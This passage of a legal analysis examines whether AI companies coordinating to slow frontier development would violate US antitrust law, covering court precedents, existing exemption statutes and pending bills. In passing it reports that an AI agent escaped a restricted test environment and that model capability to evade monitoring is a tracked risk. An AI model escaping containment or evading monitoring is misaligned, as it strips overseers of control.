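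OpenAI's reasons for the proposal could also help the plaintiffs. The company argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The safety concern is sensible, but OpenAI is also saying that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage and that a common rule would reduce that disadvantage. And because OpenAI managed to pause alone, a judge might doubt that a safety pause needs antitrust immunity.

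### What Anthropic's reply adds

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He said laboratories could use Pachocki's idea "individually," with each adopting common limits and committing not to cross them.

The word "individually" matters under Section 1 because a company that announces a limit and keeps it whatever its rivals do has a good argument that it acted alone. If its promise depends on its rivals making the same one, the arrangement starts to look like the film distributors' plan in *Interstate Circuit*. Kaplan's offer to work on measures is not an agreement to any limit. But the *Buist* plaintiffs already treat public essays and replies as an offer and acceptance, and they would probably read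 this exchange the same way.

Kaplan also identified three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his examples. Loss measures what a model learns in pretraining, when it reads large amounts of text, but not what it learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

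Companies could also game the measure by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Alongside loss, he would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

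These objections do not directly affect immunity, which would require a statute even if the measure were perfect. They would matter if the companies had to defend the limit as reasonable. A plaintiff could use Kaplan's own figures to argue that the limit restrains competition without reliably stopping the most capable models. Adding his other measures might improve the limit, but someone would have to weigh them against each other. The more discretion this required, the more a court would want to know who exercised it.

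A statute could change the answer by letting an agency choose the measures, set the ceiling and supervise the companies' compliance. Amodei has asked Congress for a speed limit on AI progress. Immunity would still depend on the statute's wording, because Congress could expressly preserve antitrust law, as it did for telecommunications. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should not escape liability simply by complying with AI legislation. Amodei was discussing tort law, but legislators could apply the same principle to antitrust.

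### Would juries misjudge national security?

In *Credit Suisse*, the Supreme Court worried that juries could not follow the "complex, sinuous line" between what securities law permitted and what it forbade. The companies could argue that jurors who struggle with share offerings may do worse with a classified test of whether a frontier model can break into a power grid, and that scaring companies away from useful cooperation could do far more harm in AI than in securities.

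Engineers from two companies might meet to compare how their models performed on a hacking test and discuss which safeguards worked. If one engineer then mentions that her company will not release its model until spring, a jury might interpret this as an innocent remark about safety or as the start of an agreement to delay.

The worry is reasonable for that meeting and for joint testing generally, but much less so for an explicit capability limit. If four companies sign a promise not to train a model that scores below 0.75, a jury can find that they made the promise without understanding loss functions. The technical disputes would mostly be about whether someone had broken it.

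Some limits would be less clear. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to spend more on safety. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently, but concede that no workable definition will perfectly separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense for a safety rule, but in an antitrust case a plaintiff could point to the harmless work it covers as proof that the companies had restrained more than they needed to.

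*Credit Suisse* also depended on having an expert regulator to replace the jury. The Court asked who but the SEC could draw the line with confidence. No agency has that job for a joint slowdown in AI, so immunity would leave the decision to the companies. Judges can reduce the risk of jury error without granting immunity. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), plaintiffs who rely on ambiguous evidence do not reach a jury unless something in the record tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The engineer's remark about spring would probably not be enough by itself.

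Judges give the executive branch unusual latitude on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let an outside board review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. But that latitude belongs to officials making decisions within their authority. A judge should hesitate to disagree if the NSA decides that a model is dangerous, but four companies that decide this among themselves cannot claim the same deference just because the NSA might have agreed.

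A court could still dismiss a case to protect state secrets, without finding immunity. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, dismissed a suit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA transport prisoners for interrogation abroad. The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, and the court ruled six to five that litigating the case would risk exposing secrets. An AI company might hope for the same if its defense depended on classified tests. But only the government can invoke the privilege, and it would have to do so for companies whose request for an exemption it has called moat-digging.

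## Statutes that expressly protect coordination, and what pending bills would add

Congress has several times written antitrust protection into statutes so that rivals can work together. At least four of these statutes could cover some cooperation among AI companies. All four set conditions, and the strongest protection requires the government's approval in advance.

These statutes make implied immunity harder to argue. A defendant in *Buist* would be asking the judge to infer that Congress silently protected a joint slowdown, although Congress usually says so when it wants to protect cooperation. The defendant would also be asking for complete immunity without having notified anyone, which is more than most of the statutes offer.

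The inference has limits. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act before the Supreme Court implied immunity in *Gordon*, and the research statute before the Court did so again in *Credit Suisse*. Neither law kept the Court from implying immunity, because neither had much to do with selling securities. An express exemption counts against a defendant mainly when it covers similar conduct and the defendant did not use it.

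### The shipping lines that filed only part of their agreement

*Carnation*, the shipping case from the previous section, shows how this works even in an industry where Congress wanted rivals to cooperate. Two groups of shipping lines had a federally approved agreement to discuss their rates. Carnation alleged that they went beyond it by reaching an understanding they never filed.

The shipping lines argued that the Shipping Act had replaced antitrust law for ocean rates, so Carnation should take its complaint to the shipping regulator. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the exemption for approved agreements left unapproved ones subject to antitrust law. It told the lower court to pause the antitrust suit, rather than dismiss it, while the regulator finished its own proceedings.

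AI companies could fairly say that their position is different because the Shipping Act made it illegal to carry out an unapproved agreement, whereas no law requires them to use the statutes below. But *Carnation* makes it hard to argue that an approved agreement also protects whatever the companies privately add to it.

### Voluntary agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the broadest protection of the four. It lets companies carry out an agreement that would otherwise violate antitrust law, if the government starts the process and supervises it:

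1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense or preparedness.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the chair of the FTC, and needs the attorney general's approval before discussing an agreement with the companies.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official announces, chairs and records. Interested people may attend unless there is a reason to close the meeting, such as classified information.
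4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor separate action could reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A company that followed these rules has a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. It must prove that the agreement covered what it did. It loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

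The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Three months is quick for this kind of procedure but slow for AI, where a company may release several models in that time.

The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a plan to hold back models that can break into power grids might qualify. A ceiling on general capability would be harder to approve, because the attorney general would have to explain why separate pauses were not enough, and OpenAI paused alone in September. The companies also cannot start the process themselves, and the administration has shown little interest in helping them slow down together.

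Section 708 also provides that nothing in the Defense Production Act gives anyone immunity from antitrust law, apart from the defenses in that section. If Commerce revived its lapsed reporting proposal under the act, a defendant therefore could not argue that the reports implied immunity for an agreement among developers.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress exempted section 708, so that section was still available in December 2026.

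### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) reduces the antitrust risk of joint research but does not remove it. Congress passed the first version in 1984 out of concern that fear of antitrust suits was discouraging American companies from sharing the cost of research. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993. The act has no expiry date.

Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win just by proving that rivals made an agreement. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest, costs and attorney's fees. In the earlier example of a $120 million loss, the companies would together owe about $120 million in damages instead of $360 million. The limit on damages also applies to similar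 state-law claims.

The definition of a joint venture is broad. It includes theoretical analysis, experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research information (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Two developers that try to break through each other's safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with released models in 2025, could probably qualify.

An agreement to slow AI development could not qualify for protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most promises to stay out of other research and development, and a pause in training fits that exclusion even more closely. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow output limits tied to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a public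 process with a time limit.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the NCRPA's notification process will rarely help AI researchers, who need to cooperate quickly and often without a formal contract. This is true of the limit on damages, which requires a written agreement and a filing, but companies can get the rule of reason without notifying anyone. An engineer who compares test results with a rival's engineer as part of a real joint study may therefore have more protection than the company's lawyers assume, although a rule-of-reason case would still be costly to defend.

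### Standards bodies

In 2004 Congress permanently extended the NCRPA's benefits to organizations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organization must use open procedures, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and work toward consensus. If it notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting work on a standard, plaintiffs can recover only actual damages from it.

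The protection covers the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. If four developers used a standards body to agree on a release schedule, the body might owe only single damages while the developers still faced treble damages. The statute also does not protect agreements to divide markets or fix prices.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which leading developers share safety information, is the obvious candidate in AI, but it would have trouble showing that it balances the interests of everyone a standard affects, as the statute requires. According to Just Security, its only members are six large companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, startups and smaller companies are not members. An established standards body with broader membership would be a safer choice to develop a common test protocol.

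### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fully exempts a narrow activity from antitrust law. Private companies may exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, and help each other prevent or deal with attacks, but only for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also overrides state antitrust laws that conflict with it.

The act's exemption covers information about security vulnerabilities, so the four developers who reported a browser flaw in the earlier example could probably rely on it for the report itself. But the act does not permit price fixing, market allocation, boycotts or exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning," and a release date that rivals do not yet know falls into that last category.

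The act's history also suggests why guidance from enforcers was not enough. Just Security recounts that companies were afraid to share threat information with competitors. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop legitimate sharing, but companies remained unsure, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. The exemption may not have changed the law much, but it made it clearer that companies could share this information.

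This is the only one of the four statutes that may have lapsed. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and then extended it to September 30, 2026. In June, a draft AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have extended it through fiscal 2035, but a long-term renewal had stalled, partly over objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ArcaMax. A company that wants to share information under the act in December 2026 should first confirm that Congress has extended it again, perhaps in a spending law. Even if the act has lapsed, it still protects exchanges companies made while it was in force.

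### What guidance and review letters can do

A company that does not qualify under any of these statutes can ask the antitrust agencies to review a plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department may reply, through its business review procedure, that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

These answers greatly reduce the chance of a federal case, and the reasoning in a favorable letter might persuade a judge that a plan is reasonable. But the department can change its mind, and its letters, like the waiver Amodei requested, do not stop customers or states from suing. Both have their own right to sue under the Clayton Act, which the department cannot waive for them. States can also enforce their own antitrust laws, and a federal letter is not an authoritative interpretation of those laws.

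Just Security considers the review procedures too slow because they often take months, but the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and the department soon cleared a plan by several distributors of medical supplies. The agencies could make the same promise for AI safety. But they can answer quickly only if the companies can describe their plan precisely, and a plan to "pace" AI is not precise enough.

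The agencies have offered less general guidance in recent years. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which had described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented from the withdrawal. His suspicion of an AI exemption therefore does not necessarily mean he opposes guidance.

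In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance. Abbott, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute were among those that asked them to address AI security. The agencies had not issued new guidance when Just Security wrote about the inquiry that summer.

### The disagreement over a new exemption

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, although a business lobby's panel might have been expected to sympathize with the companies. The most common answer was that guidance would help. The Chamber published the answers without names or the number of people who held each view, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of professional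 opinion.

The experts disagreed about what existing law can handle. One thought a standards organization could address safety under current rules. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly because the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third argued that courts should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, and thought *Professional Engineers* might forbid it. That expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw guidance that becomes outdated. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination and warned of a "slippery slope" otherwise.

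The case for a statute rests on evidence that companies are avoiding useful work. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." Just Security quotes the testimony and adds that developers' employees often give the same explanation in private. The article acknowledges that companies have other reasons not to help their rivals, and legal advice is a convenient excuse. But Meserole identified a specific conversation that members had not had, which is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty.

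### The bill that would exempt joint delays

The most relevant bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which supporters call the CATS Act and which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored. It was introduced on July 23, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver. The U.S. House of Representatives' companion bill of the same name (2026) also had sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee.

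The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of security risk without violating antitrust law. They include models that help build biological or cyber weapons, models that people can no longer control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes likely. The bill also covers theft or distillation by China and a few other countries.

The second part of the exemption goes much further and would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI to reduce one of the risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

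An earlier version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected exchanging information or assistance to coordinate such strategies. The current bill would protect the agreements themselves. This protection would be narrower than a general exemption for AI companies, but it would cover the kind of conduct that the *Buist* plaintiffs allege.

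A Just Security article gives an example of how companies might use the bill. Suppose several American developers have models with similar hacking abilities, and each would limit its model to trusted partners so that Chinese companies cannot distill it. If one developer releases its model to everyone, the others' caution achieves little. They would need to agree on a limited release, but that agreement could look like an output limit and be illegal per se. The article supports the bill, and its writers developed an earlier proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. The example is still a good one, because no developer could solve the problem by acting alone.

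The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial" part of an action to serve other purposes. It could be difficult to show that OpenAI's proposed capability limits meet this condition, because OpenAI also argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. A plaintiff would argue that this second purpose was substantial. OpenAI could reply that the rule makes safety possible by protecting cautious companies from competition.

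The exemption would also be slower to use than implied immunity because it depends on proof of purpose, and a dispute over good faith usually requires internal messages and testimony. A company with a valid exemption could still spend years defending itself.

### How the bill compares with section 708

The CATS Act would give companies protection similar to section 708's, with much less supervision. They would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval or have to wait for an answer, so they could stop training the day after sending notice. No official would attend their meetings, and the bill sets no end date for the agreement.

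The attorney general could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall. Unlike section 708, the bill does not require officials to look for a less restrictive alternative. It also keeps the notices from the public, so subscribers might not know that an agreement existed.

Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would remain illegal. However, the bill's list of forbidden practices applies to the exemption for sharing information and does not mention the exemption for joint delays. An agreement about prices would probably fall outside both exemptions anyway. A joint refusal to supply certain customers is harder to classify, because it is both a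 boycott and a limit on the use of AI.

The list also omits the 2015 act's ban on exchanging future competitive plans. That makes sense for agreed delays, which require companies to discuss some future plans, but it also removes a useful safeguard from ordinary information sharing. Congress could restore the ban for information sharing while letting companies disclose the dates they need for a notified delay.

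The table applies the existing statutes and the CATS Act to the four agreements from the previous section.

| Agreement | Best existing statute | What it offers now | What the CATS Act would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing software flaws | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, if still in force | Exemption for exchanging the information | Protection for sharing other AI risks, such as distillation |
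| Common test protocol | NCRPA | Rule of reason, plus single damages after notification | Exemption for sharing tests and results for a listed security purpose |
| Delays after separate requests | Section 708, if the government starts the process | Defense for a joint delay within the approved terms | Exemption for a joint delay after notice to the Justice Department |
| Capability limit | Section 708, if the government starts the process | Defense if the attorney general finds no less restrictive option | Exemption if the companies prove that the limit targets a listed risk |

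The CATS Act would not protect anything the *Buist* defendants had already agreed to, because its exemption for delays requires advance notice. The bill is also weak evidence that no protection exists yet, though the plaintiffs might cite it for that. Legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify existing rights, and the Supreme Court has warned against drawing conclusions from what Congress failed to pass. If the bill becomes law, future plaintiffs would have a stronger argument when defendants failed to give notice, because *Carnation* would then apply almost directly.

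According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Google supported the bill and praised it for giving the industry "clear rules of the road." Google is one of the *Buist* defendants, but asking for clarity is weaker than admitting that its current conduct is illegal.

### The FRONTIER Act and common verifiers

Three other proposals would regulate frontier developers directly, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Its comparison of the proposals mentions no power to approve agreements among companies and no antitrust exemption.

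The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the version Obernolte introduced in July, would put a new under secretary for AI security in charge. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for yearly audits. Independent verifiers licensed by the under secretary would also assess the largest developers. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

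These duties apply to each developer separately. The under secretary would approve a verifier's methods, but the bill's rulemaking section provides no procedure for approving an agreement among the verifier's customers. Three developers that hired the same verifier might face the same tests without agreeing on anything, but the verifier's license would not cover a promise among them to stop training whenever any one of them failed a test.

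One provision, which would require developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted industry practices into their frameworks, could help defendants a little. A company could argue that Congress expected the industry to develop common practices, and that antitrust suits would discourage companies from doing so. The footnote in *National Gerimedical* left open a similar argument for cooperation that government planners had asked for. The argument might help defend a shared test, but an agreement to cap capability would go well beyond describing good practice.

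Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe her version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. A defendant would therefore have less regulatory authority to cite under her bill than under the other two proposals.

### The MONITOR Act and approval before release

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

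The act would provide the statutory basis that the White House review lacks. A developer that held back a model because the regulator had refused to approve it would be obeying the law and would not need antitrust immunity.

The outcome would be less certain if developers promised one another to wait for the regulator's decisions. They could now show that the government had real power over release dates. But, as in *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad*, the regulator's power over each release would not necessarily extend to an agreement among developers about releases. The claim of immunity would be even weaker if they agreed to hold a model back for another month after the regulator had approved it.

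### The SAFE AI Act and limits on speed

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government power over the pace of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

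Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

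If CAISI ordered four developers to keep their models' yearly improvement below the same figure, they would not need immunity for obeying. But antitrust law would still apply if they secretly agreed on a lower figure.

The outcome would be harder to predict if the companies chose the figure themselves. Four developers might meet, agree on a limit and each submit it to CAISI. If CAISI held hearings, demanded changes and accepted the result, the developers would have an immunity claim much like that of the exchanges in *Gordon*. If CAISI accepted the four matching forms without knowing about the meeting, the developers would be closer to the shipping lines in *Carnation*.

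Congress could settle whether immunity applies by adding an antitrust clause. It could let CAISI approve joint limits and exempt the ones it approves. It could also expressly preserve antitrust law, as it did in the Telecommunications Act, which would defeat implied immunity even if CAISI had full power over the speed of development. A company's lawyer should check the latest full text of any of the three proposals for both kinds of clause before relying on it. The wording may still change, since Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments.
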